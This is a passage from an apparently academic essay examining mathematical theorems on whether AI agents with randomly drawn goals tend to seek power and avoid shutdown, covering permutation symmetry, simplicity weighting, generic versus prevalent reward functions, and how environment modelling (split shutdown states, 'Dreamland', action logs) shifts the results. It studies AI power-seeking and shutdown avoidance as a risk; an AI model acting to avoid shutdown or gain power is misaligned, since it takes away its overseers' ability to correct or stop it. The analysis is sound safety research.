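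Suppose one position gives three outcomes a probability of ⅓ each, while another lets the agent raise the probability of any one outcome to 0.4 and leaves the other two at 0.3. Every agent with a preference among the outcomes chooses the second position and will accept some risk to reach it. For example, with utilities of 1, ½ and 0, the first position is worth 0.5 and the second 0.55, so the agent would accept up to a 9 per cent chance of getting the worst outcome instead.

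Gallow warns that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney concedes that Propositions 1 and 2 are elementary but replies that they have consequences for behaviour, such as this willingness to take risks. He also applies them to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery. If it could get the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival offers at least as much. Free information never removes a lottery either, because the agent can ignore it. These arguments don't apply in a grand world decision, because surviving and being destroyed never lead to the same world.

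Tarsney accepts that few real choices satisfy either relation, since most acts close off some possibilities that others leave open.

### Relabelled outcomes

*Permuted inclusion* covers more cases. Under it, one position ranks at least as high as another if some permutation of the outcomes turns every lottery available in the second into one available in the first. A choice among A, B and C therefore ranks above shutdown.

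Proposition 3 states that permuted inclusion is weakly convergent. When the permutation swaps outcomes in pairs, this follows from the swap argument behind the orbit theorems, because symmetry makes the swapped utilities as probable as the original ones.

Even if the larger set has extra lotteries, the agent need not be more likely to choose it. Tarsney gives an example with three lotteries:

| Lottery | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
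|---|---|---|---|
| Going up | ½ | ⅓ | ⅙ |
| Going down, first option | ⅓ | ½ | ⅙ |
| Going down, second option | ⅙ | ⅔ | ⅙ |

Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery for going up into the first option for going down. But the second option for going down is useful only to agents that prefer outcome 2 to outcome 1, and they would go down anyway. So the agent is equally likely to go up or down.

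Tarsney allows any permutation in Proposition 3, including rotations, and this makes the proposition too broad. Rotating the lottery (½, ⅓, ⅙) gives (⅙, ½, ⅓). Each is a relabelling of the other, so the proposition implies that an agent is equally likely to choose either. Now suppose that one outcome has a utility close to 1, that the other two have utilities close to 0, and that each outcome is equally likely to be the good one. The second lottery is better if the good outcome is 2 or 3, so the agent chooses it with probability ⅔. (Adding a small probability of drawing any other utility function makes the distribution regular and barely changes this result.)

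The proof works for swaps because a swap is its own inverse. The orbit theorems use only swaps in the corresponding step. Tarsney's Proposition 4, which combines permutation with interiority to get strict convergence, must also be restricted to swaps. Gallow's conditions don't need this restriction, because reflection makes any two different lotteries equally likely choices.

### No complete ranking

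Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no complete ranking of positions by power can ensure that random agents tend to choose higher-ranked positions under all the distributions he allows.

His proof compares two positions, each with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability ⅓. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to probability ½, leaving each of the others with probability ⅙. If one outcome has utility 0 and the rest have utility 1, the agent's best expected utility is 1 in the first position and ⅚ in the second. If one outcome has utility 1 and the rest have utility 0, it is ⅓ in the first and ½ in the second.

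Either pattern becomes symmetric if the exceptional outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, and regular distributions can come arbitrarily close to both. An agent that is easy to please therefore tends to want protection against the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please tends to want a better chance of the best. We can't infer which kind of agent we have from not knowing which outcome is which.

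If we add Gallow's reflection symmetry, the two positions are equally likely to be chosen, provided ties have probability zero. The first position is better exactly when the two middle utilities have a larger sum than the highest and lowest, and reversing all the utilities reverses that inequality. But the symmetry assumes that agents are as likely to be easy to please as hard to please, which we might not know.

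### Why near-absolute power is different

An agent has *absolute power* if it can bring about any outcome with certainty. Every lottery is then available to it, so no other position can be better for it, whatever its goals. Tarsney adds that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because a small change in the available lotteries changes expected utility only slightly.

An agent that can secure any outcome it chooses with a probability of at least 99 per cent can get within 0.01 of the highest possible utility. Another position can be better only if it also comes within 0.01 of that maximum. It therefore matters little here whether an agent is easy or hard to please, except that an agent that is easy to please may have less to gain.

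This result is about having power, and seeking it can still take too much effort or be too risky. Tarsney expects convergence to be much less useful for prediction in a world with many competing agents, none of which can get close to absolute power. An agent might also dislike the act of seeking power in itself, which would rule out any guarantee of probability one. One agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. For example, if everyone ordering a shared pizza would defer to anybody's suggestion, each person has absolute power over the toppings.

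### Goals weighted by simplicity

Permutation symmetry gives a simple goal no more weight than a complicated rearrangement of it. If we expect simple goals to be more common, we can give each goal R a weight of

w(R) = 2^(−K(R)),

where K(R) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes R in some fixed programming language. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, and dividing each by the total turns them into probabilities.

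Suppose a swap φ of states turns every goal that favours a small set of options into one that favours a larger set. To compute the swapped goal φR, we can take the program for R and add instructions for carrying out the swap. If those instructions take c bits, then

K(φR) ≤ K(R) + c, so w(φR) ≥ 2^(−c) w(R).

Different goals remain different after the swap. Adding up their weights therefore shows that the goals favouring the larger set have at least 2^(−c) times the total weight of those favouring the smaller set. Ignoring ties, their share is at least

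1/(1 + 2^c).

This is ⅓ if the swap costs one bit, but only about one in a thousand if it costs ten.

The larger set can lose its majority. Consider four goals, each of which values only one of shutdown, A, B and C. If the shutdown goal takes 3 bits to describe in the language and each of the others takes 13, the shutdown goal has 1,024 times the weight of each other goal, and the agent chooses shutdown with a probability of 99.7 per cent. If the goal that values A had the 3-bit description instead, the agent would almost certainly choose A.

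Using many swaps doesn't restore a guaranteed majority, as it did when we counted permutations. If each swap has its own code, and no code is the beginning of another, then the costs c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on must satisfy

2^(−c₁) + 2^(−c₂) + 2^(−c₃) + … ≤ 1.

This argument therefore can't prove that the larger set has more weight than the smaller one, however many swaps we use. The larger set's actual share may still be much higher.

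The guaranteed share can also be tiny. Naming two states out of 1,000 takes about 20 bits, which reduces the guarantee to about one in a million. A program could instead search for a suitable permutation, but it would then need a description of the environment. If that took 100 bits, the guaranteed share would be below 10⁻³⁰. The derivation shows that simplicity can't eliminate power-seeking goals entirely, but they could still be extremely rare in a complicated environment.

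Propositions 1 and 2 depend less on how goals are drawn, because their proofs don't use permutation symmetry. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, it is at least as good as the other for every goal, simple or complicated. But Proposition 2 guarantees probability one only if we exclude the goal that values all outcomes equally. That goal is among the simplest, so it would otherwise have considerable weight.

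### What ignorance can justify

The approaches give different answers for the choice among shutdown, A, B and C:

| Approach | Assumption about goals | Probability that shutdown is best |
|---|---|---|
| Gallow, sampled randomly | Common average, reflection symmetry, independence | Between ⅛ and ½ |
| Gallow, sampled normally | Independent draws from one normal distribution | ¼ |
| Tarsney | Permutation symmetry, regularity, non-uniformity | ¼, if ties have probability zero |
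| Simplicity | Each swap of shutdown with A, B or C costs at most c bits | At most 2^c/(3 + 2^c), ignoring ties |

Permutation symmetry is reasonable if we have no evidence that distinguishes one outcome from another. But it is still a substantive claim, because it makes shutdown exactly as likely as A to be the agent's favourite. Similarly, not knowing how a coin is weighted is different from knowing that it is fair. If we don't know whether the agent's designers gave it a goal that favours shutdown, we may have no good reason to settle on a probability of ¼.

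We could express this deeper ignorance by also considering asymmetric distributions. We could then predict nothing from permuted inclusion, since under one of those distributions the agent would almost certainly want shutdown. Plain inclusion would still hold, but it doesn't apply to this example, where each option leads to an outcome that the others can't reach.

How much precision we need depends on the conclusion. Bostrom's claim about a default outcome requires catastrophe to be likely, and Gallow is right that a small bias doesn't establish this. Tarsney notes that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be enough to worry about. But his theorems don't supply that figure for real systems, and he offers no argument that the goals of real systems will resemble random draws. Whether they do depends on how people design and train the systems.

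## Is power-seeking typical in either mathematical sense?

A prediction about randomly drawn goals needs a probability distribution over them. If avoiding shutdown were optimal for a residual or prevalent set of reward functions, we could call it typical without choosing a distribution. It follows from the definitions that, in a finite environment, avoiding shutdown is typical in either sense only if no reward function makes shutting down strictly best.

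### A strict preference survives small changes

Let γ be below 1. In the MDPs of Turner and colleagues, each policy has a fixed visit distribution, and its value is the sum of the rewards weighted by those visits. There are finitely many policies, so the best value the agent can get after a given action is the largest of finitely many weighted sums, which varies continuously with the rewards. If one action is strictly better than all the others, it therefore remains so after any small enough change to the rewards. The reward functions that strictly favour a given action thus form an open set.

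In the four-outcome example, suppose shutdown has reward 4 and the best alternative, A, has reward 3. With γ = 0.9, the rewards that depend on the agent's choice have a total weight of 9, so shutting down is worth 36 and going to A is worth 27. If every reward changes by less than 0.5, each value changes by less than 4.5, and shutting down remains best.

This open set is rarely empty. Suppose one action in an MDP leads with certainty to an inescapable shutdown state, and the other actions don't lead there on the first step. If the shutdown state has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, shutting down at once is worth γ/(1 − γ). Any other first step is worth at most γ²/(1 − γ), because the rewards start at least one step later. With γ = 0.9, these values are 9 and at most 8.1. Immediate shutdown is also strictly optimal for every reward function that differs from this one by less than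 (1 − γ)/2 in each state, or 0.05 when γ = 0.9.

Residual and prevalent sets are both dense, so they contain points of every non-empty open set. The set of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal contains no points of the open set we have just found, so it is neither residual nor prevalent. The set for which shutting down is optimal is also neither residual nor prevalent, as long as at least one reward function strictly favours another action.

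The same holds for an agent that maximises its average reward. It has finitely many possible long-run behaviours, and changing each reward by less than ε changes each average by less than ε. If shutdown has a reward of 1 and all other states have 0, ending in shutdown remains strictly best if each reward changes by less than ½.

### Why the two notions cannot disagree here

Two different visit distributions have the same value only if the rewards satisfy a particular linear equation. The reward functions that satisfy it form a hyperplane, which has zero volume and contains no ball. With finitely many policies there are finitely many of these hyperplanes, and they divide the space into finitely many open regions. Within each region, a single visit distribution is strictly best.

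So any way of behaving is either strictly best throughout some region or optimal only on the slices, which are both meagre and null. In the first case, the reward functions that favour it are not negligible in either sense. In the eight-state example, alternating between R₁ and R₂ is optimal only if the two states have equal rewards, so "optimal policies don't alternate between R₁ and R₂" is both generic and true of almost every reward function. The same would hold for "optimal policies avoid shutdown" if every way of shutting down were optimal only on the slices.

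The two notions gave different answers for dynamical systems because a generic system had to satisfy infinitely many conditions. Here a finite number of linear inequalities determines which action is best, so the set of reward functions that favor a given action cannot be residual and also have measure zero. Turner and colleagues claim in their theorems that power-seeking is optimal for a majority of reward functions, which still allows the exceptions to fill an open region.

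The POWER results compare distributions over reward functions, but a similar argument applies. Let the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and consider a distribution that gives more than half its probability to the function with reward 1 in the terminal state and 0 elsewhere. The terminal state then has POWER above ½, while R₁ has POWER below ½. POWER is the average of a bounded continuous function of the rewards, so it varies continuously with the distribution in the weak topology that Chen and Xiong used for priors. The distributions for which the terminal state has more POWER than R₁ therefore form a non-empty open set, so the opposite ranking is not generic.

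### What a majority needs in addition

A majority, unlike genericity or prevalence, depends on how we weight the cases. To see how much this matters, return to the four outcomes. Draw the rewards of A, B and C independently and uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1. Draw shutdown's reward independently from the same interval, but let the probability that it falls below x be xᵃ, for some a > 0. Shutdown is best if all three other rewards fall below its own. Given that its reward is x, this has probability x³, so overall

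P(shutdown is best) = ∫₀¹ x³ · a xᵃ⁻¹ dx = a/(a + 3).

If *a* is a whole number, we can get this result without the integral. The highest of *a* uniform draws falls below x with probability xᵃ, so we can think of shutdown as having *a* draws while A, B and C have one each. All *a* + 3 draws are equally likely to be the highest, and *a* of them belong to shutdown.

| a | Probability that shutdown is best |
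|---|---|
| 1/33 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.75 |
| 297 | 0.99 |

All these distributions have positive density throughout the interior of the four-dimensional cube of possible rewards, so they assign probability zero to the same sets of reward functions, those with zero volume. Knowing every null set and every meagre set would not help us choose between a probability of 0.01 and one of 0.99.

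The orbit theorem is true for every a. When a = 297, the distribution has four permuted versions, one for each state that could get the unusual reward. Shutdown is best with probability 0.99 in one version and 1/300 in each of the other three. So shutdown is probably not best in three of the four versions, and the average of the four probabilities is exactly ¼.

We can also obtain these distributions by raising a uniformly distributed shutdown reward to the power 1/a. This transformation keeps the order of shutdown's possible rewards and preserves both null sets and residual sets. But it changes the majority because it changes how shutdown's reward compares with the others.

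### When more power is typical in both senses

Some claims about power hold both generically and almost everywhere. Tarsney's Proposition 2 covers the case where one position's lotteries lie entirely in the interior of another's. It shows that every agent prefers the position with the larger set, except an agent that values all outcomes equally, which is indifferent.

In the earlier example, where the better position lets the agent raise any one of three equal probabilities to 0.4 and leave the others at 0.3, the difference in expected utility is

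0.1 × (highest utility − average utility).

This is zero only if all three utilities are equal. The constant utility functions form a line in three-dimensional space, and a line has zero volume and contains no ball. They are also negligible with more outcomes, including in an infinite-dimensional function space, since Hunt and colleagues note that every proper subspace is shy. The constants are nowhere dense because they form a closed set that contains no ball. Preferring the larger set is therefore both generic and prevalent.

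Tarsney's separate assumption that constant utility functions have probability zero therefore holds automatically for any distribution with a density.

This preference persists if moving to the better position carries a small probability p of ending up with outcome 1 instead. If p is below 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent, every agent with a non-constant utility function still moves. The agents with the least to gain relative to the risk are those that value outcomes 2 and 3 equally and outcome 1 less. With utilities of 0, 1 and 1, staying is worth 0.667. At a risk of 5 per cent, moving is worth 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the agent stays. Agents with sufficiently similar utilities also stay, so moving is no longer typical in either sense at this level of risk.

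Plain inclusion gives a weaker result. An agent that can secure outcome 1 or 2 benefits from also being able to secure outcome 3 only if outcome 3 is its favourite. The agents that benefit fill a solid region, as do the rest, so neither group is negligible.

In an MDP with γ below 1, interiority is hard to achieve because the agent collects rewards on the way to its options. In the four-outcome example with a waiting state W, a reward of −1 for W and 0 for every other state makes shutting down strictly better than entering W, even though W leads to three end states. In general, a large enough penalty on the state that one action enters makes another action better, provided the agent can avoid that state after taking the other action.

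### Shifting rewards and permuting them

Prevalence and the orbit theorems both start from an arbitrary case and use a symmetry of the space to randomise it. A proof of prevalence adds a random perturbation to the starting point, while counting an orbit amounts to applying a random permutation.

Prevalence uses a different kind of symmetry, though, namely shifts. Adding 10 to shutdown's reward makes every reward function with values between 0 and 1 favour shutdown. More generally, doubling all the rewards doesn't change which action is best, so the region that favours shutdown contains arbitrarily large balls. A large enough shift can therefore move any compact set of reward functions into that region, or out of it.

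We therefore cannot use shifts to measure the share of reward functions that favour shutdown. Hunt and colleagues' relative prevalence is undefined here, as it was for the functions with a positive integral. Permutations, however, give finite orbits, whose members we can count.

The general theory of symmetry groups explains the difference. A *Haar measure* assigns sizes to sets of symmetries, and a set's size doesn't change when we combine every member with the same symmetry. Elekes and Nagy explain that such a measure exists only if the group is locally compact, meaning that every element has a neighbourhood contained in a compact set. If the whole group is compact, its total size is finite, so we can turn sizes into probabilities.

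| Symmetries | Haar measure | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Permutations of finitely many states | Finite (a count) | Proportions |
| Shifts in n dimensions | Infinite (volume) | Null sets, but no overall proportions |
| Shifts of an infinite-dimensional function space | None | Nothing, so we have to use shy sets |
| Permutations of infinitely many states | None | Nothing, so we have to use shy sets |

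For permutations of finitely many states, "almost every" means "every", which is too demanding to be useful. Each of the 24 permutations of four rewards has probability 1/24, so only the empty set has probability zero. Elekes and Nagy observe that the empty set is also the only Haar null set in any countable group. A weaker claim about permutations therefore has to specify a proportion.

### Infinitely many states

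When the set of states is countably infinite, we can no longer count the members of an orbit or draw a permutation uniformly at random. A uniformly random permutation would send state 1 to each position with equal probability. These probabilities must sum to 1, but infinitely many equal probabilities sum to either zero or infinity.

There isn't even a Haar measure with infinite total size. Darji, Elekes and colleagues (2017) note in *The structure of random automorphisms of countable structures* that in a compact set of permutations, each state has only finitely many possible images. Two permutations count as close if they agree on a long initial list of states, but this still leaves infinitely many possible images for the next state, so no neighbourhood fits inside a compact set.

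We can still define shy sets of permutations. A Borel set B is shy, or Haar null, if there is a probability distribution over permutations that assigns probability zero to gBh for all permutations g and h. The set gBh contains the permutations we get by applying h, then a member of B, then g. Composing with g and h replaces adding a fixed vector in the vector-space definition.

Even with infinitely many end states, avoiding shutdown is neither generic nor prevalent if one reward is higher than all the others. With n end states and n different rewards, shutdown is best in 1/n of the permutations, and this fraction tends to zero as n grows. In the infinite case, however, the permutations that give the top reward to shutdown form a non-empty open set, because whether a permutation does this depends on a single image. Swapping shutdown with any other end state turns this set into the set of permutations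 that give the top reward to that other state. Countably many such copies cover the whole group. If one were meagre or shy, they all would be, and so would the whole group, which is impossible.

Part of the orbit theorem's proof still works for both senses. Suppose a swap φ turns every permutation that favours a small set of options into one that favours a larger set. If the permutations that favour the larger set were negligible in either sense, those that favour the smaller set would be too, because φ maps them into a negligible set. So favouring the smaller set can't be typical in either sense. This is much weaker than showing that a majority of permutations favour the larger set, but it doesn't require a uniform distribution.

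The two notions can also disagree about reward functions when there are infinitely many states. *Haar meager sets revisited* (2015) shows that the space of all infinite sequences of whole numbers is the union of a shy set and a meagre set, using long runs of even numbers. In a simplified version, a sequence belongs to the set A if, for infinitely many n, the entries from position n + 1 to position 2n are all even. We can extend any finite opening to include such a run, so A is residual. But if we add 0 or 1 to each entry according to a separate fair coin toss, the entries from n + 1 to 2n are all even with probability 2⁻ⁿ, whatever sequence we started with. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability one this happens for only finitely many n, and A is shy. Whether rewards are even or odd has no direct bearing on what an agent prefers, so this example doesn't show that the two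 notions disagree about shutdown.

### The cycles of a typical permutation

The two notions also disagree about permutations. Applying a permutation repeatedly to a state either eventually brings it back to where it started, which gives a finite cycle, or never does, which gives an infinite one. Dougherty and Mycielski (1994) showed in *The prevalence of permutations with infinite cycles* that a generic permutation has only finite cycles, whereas almost every permutation has infinitely many infinite cycles and only finitely many finite ones.

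The topological half is easy to prove. Finitely many images determine whether a given state lies in a particular finite cycle, so the permutations that put the state in some finite cycle form an open set. This set is also dense. If only finitely many images are known, we can follow the state forwards to a state whose image is still free and backwards to a state that nothing yet maps to, then close the cycle by sending the first to the second. Intersecting these sets over all states gives a residual set of permutations with only finite cycles.

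A similar argument shows that, for each length, having at least N cycles of that length is an open and dense condition. A generic permutation therefore has infinitely many cycles of every finite length, including infinitely many fixed states. Any two permutations like this differ only in how we label the states.

For the other half, we need a random permutation that keeps its infinite cycles after we compose it with any fixed permutations. Roughly speaking, suppose state j has about 2ʲ possible images, all about equally likely. A trajectory closes when the last state in the cycle goes back to the first, and only one image does this. Fixed permutations applied before or after the random one can change which image closes the cycle, but they don't reduce the number of possible images. The expected number of finite cycles is therefore at most about ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. With probability one there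 are finitely many, and they contain only finitely many states, so all the other states lie in infinite cycles. (Showing that there are infinitely many infinite cycles takes further work.)

Dougherty and Mycielski also proved that prevalence doesn't determine the number of finite cycles. For example, permutations with exactly three fixed states and infinitely many infinite cycles do not form a shy set, and neither do those with no finite cycles. So countably many types of permutation are non-negligible in the sense of prevalence, whereas generic permutations are all of one type.

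A stricter topological notion removes the direct conflict, because neither kind of permutation is negligible under it. Elekes and Nagy credit Udayan Darji with introducing *Haar meagre* sets in 2013. The definition resembles that of shy sets, but it requires a set's shifted copies to have meagre intersections with a suitable compact family, instead of intersections of probability zero. Every Haar meagre set is meagre, so the permutations with only finite cycles, which form a residual set, are not Haar meagre. Those with infinitely many infinite cycles and no finite ones aren't Haar meagre either. Darji and colleagues note that this set contains a shifted copy of every compact set of permutations, so no compact family can satisfy the definition.

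Uniformly random permutations of a large finite set look more like prevalent permutations than generic ones. With n states, the cycle containing a given state is equally likely to have any length from 1 to n. With a million states, that cycle has a 99.9 per cent chance of being longer than 1,000. The average number of fixed states is one for every n, whereas a generic permutation of an infinite set has infinitely many fixed states.

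But if we shuffle an infinite set of states in blocks of ten, so that the first ten change places only among themselves, then the next ten, and so on, no cycle is longer than ten. The resulting permutation always belongs to a shy set, which is an example of Stinchcombe's gap between prevalence and probability.

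## Does the result depend on how the environment is modelled?

Every count of reward functions so far has assumed a list of states and rules for moving between them. Whoever describes the environment chooses both, and different reasonable choices can produce different majorities.

### Splitting shutdown

A computer can be off in many ways. Its disk may be full or empty, and the clock on the wall may show any time of day. Suppose we split shutdown in the four-outcome example into d separate end states, and draw all the rewards independently from one continuous distribution. Each of the d + 3 end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

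P(some form of shutdown is best) = d/(d + 3).

With ten forms of shutdown, for example, the probability that shutdown is best is about 0.77. With ten versions each of A, B and C and a single shutdown state, it falls to 1/31, or about 3 per cent.

The previous section obtained the same formula by keeping one shutdown state and changing the distribution of its reward. Splitting shutdown into more states therefore has the same effect as assuming that agents tend to like it more. The orbit theorems hold for every d, but once d exceeds 3, most permutations favour some form of shutdown.

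In the Pac-Man example, Turner and colleagues chose a model in which the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the game, so deaths at different moments count as different end states. The many alternatives to dying immediately therefore include many ways of dying later.

### Dreamland

Thorstad (2026) bases an objection on this sensitivity in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He takes the eight-state environment, where the agent can go left, go right or enter a terminal state, and replaces the terminal state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state there to any other in one step, but it can never leave. The states might represent harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

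If Dreamland has just three states, and the agent can also stay in each of them, swapping them with the three states on the right turns everything the agent can do by going right into something it can do in Dreamland. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland is then at least as likely to be optimal as going right, for most distributions and at every discount rate. Entering is even more likely to be optimal if Dreamland is larger. If it has 96 states and all rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, an agent that maximises its average reward enters it with a probability of at least 96 per cent, because there are only four states elsewhere that it could settle in.

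Thorstad presents defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers can easily remedy shutdown avoidance by offering agents a Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them similarly, they abandon the counting argument. Such an agent might treat Dreamland much like a single shutdown state, so one could infer little about its behaviour from the number of states. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply.

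The reply is a good one. Suppose there are 100 forms of shutdown and all the rewards have the same normal distribution. If the rewards are independent, some form of shutdown is best with probability 0.97. The probability falls to about 0.32 if the rewards of any two forms of shutdown have a correlation of 0.99, and to 0.25 if those rewards are always equal. A defender can therefore dismiss Dreamland and still make a probabilistic argument.

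But that argument depends on an assumption about which states are alike, and that assumption doesn't come from the orbits. If a reward function gives nearly equal rewards to the 100 forms of shutdown, most of its permutations spread those rewards among all 103 end states. The assumption must also cover how alike A, B and C are, because if the agent hardly distinguished between them, shutdown would be best about half the time.

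### A log of the agent's actions

In an online debate about the theorems, a critic proposed a change to the environment that removes the tendency. The change adds to each state a record of every action the agent has taken. The record affects nothing else, but no two sequences of actions now lead to the same state.

A machine has two buttons. On the first step, one button switches it off and the other keeps it on. If it stays on, nine further presses lead to one of 2⁹ = 512 end states. If it is off, further presses do nothing. Without a log of the presses, there are 513 end states, so for an agent that maximises its average reward, switching off is best with probability 1/513 if rewards are independent and identically distributed. If the state also includes a log of every press, 512 different records can follow switching off, as many as can follow staying on, so each first press is best with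 probability ½. If the log never ends, the states form an infinite tree that looks the same from every point, so they all have the same POWER.

Turner agreed that the tendency disappears when we spread rewards evenly over the enlarged set of states, but replied that this changes the goals under discussion. Independent rewards on the original states correspond to rewards on the enlarged states that ignore the log, and an agent with those rewards still avoids shutdown. He also thought the log artificial because, unlike a security camera, it keeps recording the choices of an agent that may no longer exist.

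The critic answered that the log needn't be a separate device. In a deterministic world whose laws can also run backwards, the complete state at any time determines the whole past, including the agent's actions (unless two actions have exactly the same effects). Shutdown could also mean sealing the agent in a small box, where its actions still leave traces, rather than destroying it. The critic found it odd that such a tiny part of the world could determine whether an argument about most goals applies, and the two did not reach agreement.

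Giving more weight to simple goals reduces the log's influence but may not remove it. A goal that assigns an arbitrary reward to each of the 1,024 possible records takes a long table to specify, so it gets little weight. But some goals about the log are very simple, such as pressing the left button first.

### Utility over whole histories

Another of Turner's examples shows how much the result depends on what an agent's utility function applies to. An agent watches a 2 × 2 grid of black or white pixels for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. Suppose it first chooses between flipping pixel 1, which switches the agent off so that its later actions don't change the image, and flipping pixel 2, which lets it continue. The table gives the number of alternatives that follow each choice, and the last column gives the share of permutations in which switching off is better, if all the utilities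 are different.

| What utility depends on | Alternatives after switching off | Alternatives after continuing | Share favouring switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image, and whether the agent is on | 1 | 8 | 1/9 |
| Whole sequence of images | 1 | 4⁴⁹ | About 3 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| Whole sequence of images and actions | 4⁴⁹ | 4⁴⁹ | ½ |

Only eight of the 16 possible images can appear at the end, because every flip changes whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. With a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, the number of image sequences available after continuing rises to 10¹⁹⁶.

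The agent has the same abilities in all three rows. When utility depends on actions as well as images, an optimal agent drawn at random appears to twitch, because no first move is better than another for a majority of utility functions. Turner concluded that the tendency depends on both the environment and the assumed structure of utility. He still expected to see it in practice, because the goals people want to give agents are usually structured.

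### What could fix the right division?

This is an old difficulty with the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving alternatives equal probabilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. John Maynard Keynes illustrated it in 1921 with a book of unknown colour. If "red" and "not red" are equally likely, the book is red with probability ½. By the same reasoning, it is black with probability ½ and blue with probability ½, but the probabilities of mutually exclusive colours cannot add up to more than 1.

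Permutation symmetry is a form of this principle. Tarsney applies it to a given finite set of outcomes, so his probabilities depend on how somebody has already divided that set.

Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle of indifference only to alternatives that can't be divided further into alternatives of the same kind. For an agent's environment, this suggests using complete physical states. But the critic's argument about reversible worlds applies to these states too. If different sequences of actions always lead to different states, each complete state records the agent's past actions, and symmetry over such states gives no reason to expect the agent to avoid shutdown.

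We might instead merge states that behave alike. Two states are *bisimilar* if each action earns the same reward in both and leads to bisimilar states with the same probabilities. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) uses a distance between states based on this idea. Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to similar distributions over next states, with the similarity of next states measured by the same distance. Splitting one state into two that together behave like the original barely changes an environment by this standard.

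This would let us treat a monotonous Dreamland as a single state. But the distance depends on the rewards, so it merges the forms of shutdown only if the agent already values them alike. Without rewards, every state would be at distance zero from every other, because the distance between two states builds up from differences in reward, now or later. Shutdown would then be the same state as A. The dynamics alone therefore can't determine the division, and we need evidence about which differences an agent's goals respond to.

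### Exact copies are exceptional

The theorems also depend on exact symmetry, meaning that one set of options must contain a copy of another. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their results that hold at every discount rate require "hard-to-satisfy environmental symmetries". Corollary 6.14, on average reward, requires states where the agent can remain forever.

A typical environment has neither of these features, in either mathematical sense of "typical". Both senses apply because an environment with n states and m actions consists of nm probability distributions over next states, and so is a point in a space of nm(n − 1) dimensions.

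The agent can remain in a state forever only if some action keeps it there with probability 1, so that every other transition from that action has probability 0. Environments where some transition has probability 0 form the boundary of the space, which has zero volume and is nowhere dense. In all other environments, each action can lead from any state to any other, so no state is terminal.

Copies are just as fragile. The options that begin with action a can contain a copy of those that begin with a′ only if some swap of states turns the next-state distribution of a′ into that of a. For any given swap, this requires equalities between probabilities that we can vary independently, so the environments that satisfy them form a null and nowhere dense set. Since there are only finitely many swaps, the environments that satisfy the condition for at least one swap also form such a set. A similar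 argument applies to Proposition 6.6, which compares the POWER of two states. In Theorem 6.13, the only copies left in a typical environment are sets that the larger set already contains. The theorem then implies only that a set of behaviours is at least as likely to include the best one as any of its subsets is.

The theorems can still be relevant to real environments, because a typical point in this space is an environment where any state can follow any other, whereas many transitions in real environments are impossible. A more realistic perturbation would change only probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Deterministic environments, such as the four-outcome example, have no such probabilities, so this perturbation would leave them unchanged. Turner and colleagues also point out that the environments researchers use in reinforcement learning tend to be regular, with several similar rooms,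 for instance. Noise that affects each room in the same way preserves the symmetry between them.

Chance events are a bigger obstacle. In a version of Pac-Man where one ghost moves at random, dying immediately leads to a known final screen, but surviving doesn't guarantee any particular one, because the screen includes the ghost's position. Swapping states never turns a certain outcome into a random one, so the argument from copies no longer applies. Turner and colleagues warn that "irregular stochasticity" can make the conditions of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and they leave sets of behaviours that are "almost similar" to future work.

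### What survives a little noise

When γ is fixed below 1, small changes to the transition probabilities have small effects on value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no action's probability of leading to any given set of states changes by more than η. Then no policy's value changes by more than

γη/(1 − γ)².

Suppose the highest reward in the four-outcome example exceeds the next highest by 0.1. The best choice is then certain to remain best if η is below 0.05(1 − γ), which is 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and 0.0005 for γ = 0.99.

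Small changes to the environment also change probabilities only slightly, provided the distribution over reward functions has a density. If an agent avoids shutdown with probability ¾ in a symmetric environment, the probability stays close to ¾ in any environment that is close enough. An approximate conclusion about a given distribution therefore doesn't require exact copies.

But the claim about every orbit can fail under arbitrarily small noise. Suppose that choosing A, B or C carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of landing in a fifth end state, E, which the agent can't reach otherwise. Let the five end states have the rewards −1, −10⁴, −10⁸, −10¹² and −10¹⁶ in some order. Whenever E is worse than shutdown, the risk of E outweighs anything the agent could gain from A, B or C. Shutdown is therefore best in 66 of the 120 permutations, compared with 30 without the risk. If the risk is smaller,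 we can get the same result by spacing the rewards further apart.

Gunter and colleagues prove a stability result for agents that do shut down. They consider an environment where every policy within some margin of optimal reaches a shutdown state within N steps on average. In any sufficiently similar environment with the same γ, every policy within half that margin of optimal reaches a shutdown state within N + 1 steps on average, provided that no other state closely resembles the shutdown states.

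Their example of "playing dead" shows why the proviso matters. They redirect every path to shutdown into an almost identical state, except that one action has a small chance δ of returning the agent to a state where it can earn more reward. With δ = 0.001, an agent that keeps trying to leave will wait 1,000 steps on average, so it looks as if it has shut down. All nearly optimal policies eventually leave, however small δ is. Whether shutdown is truly terminal can therefore greatly affect what the agent does later, even when it barely affects the distance between the two environments.

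### Patience and noise

The guarantee of stability shrinks to nothing as γ approaches 1, and for POWER the limit itself changes. Suppose that at each step there is a probability ε that the agent lands in a uniformly random state, whatever it does. The optimal value of a state s then satisfies

V(s) = R(s) + γ(1 − ε) × (best expected value of the next state) + γε × (average value of all states).

The last term is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The agent acts exactly like one in the noise-free environment with a discount rate of γ(1 − ε).

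In the earlier example with a waiting state W, the POWER of W exceeds that of shutdown by ¼ if rewards are independent and uniform and there is no noise. Noise multiplies this difference by

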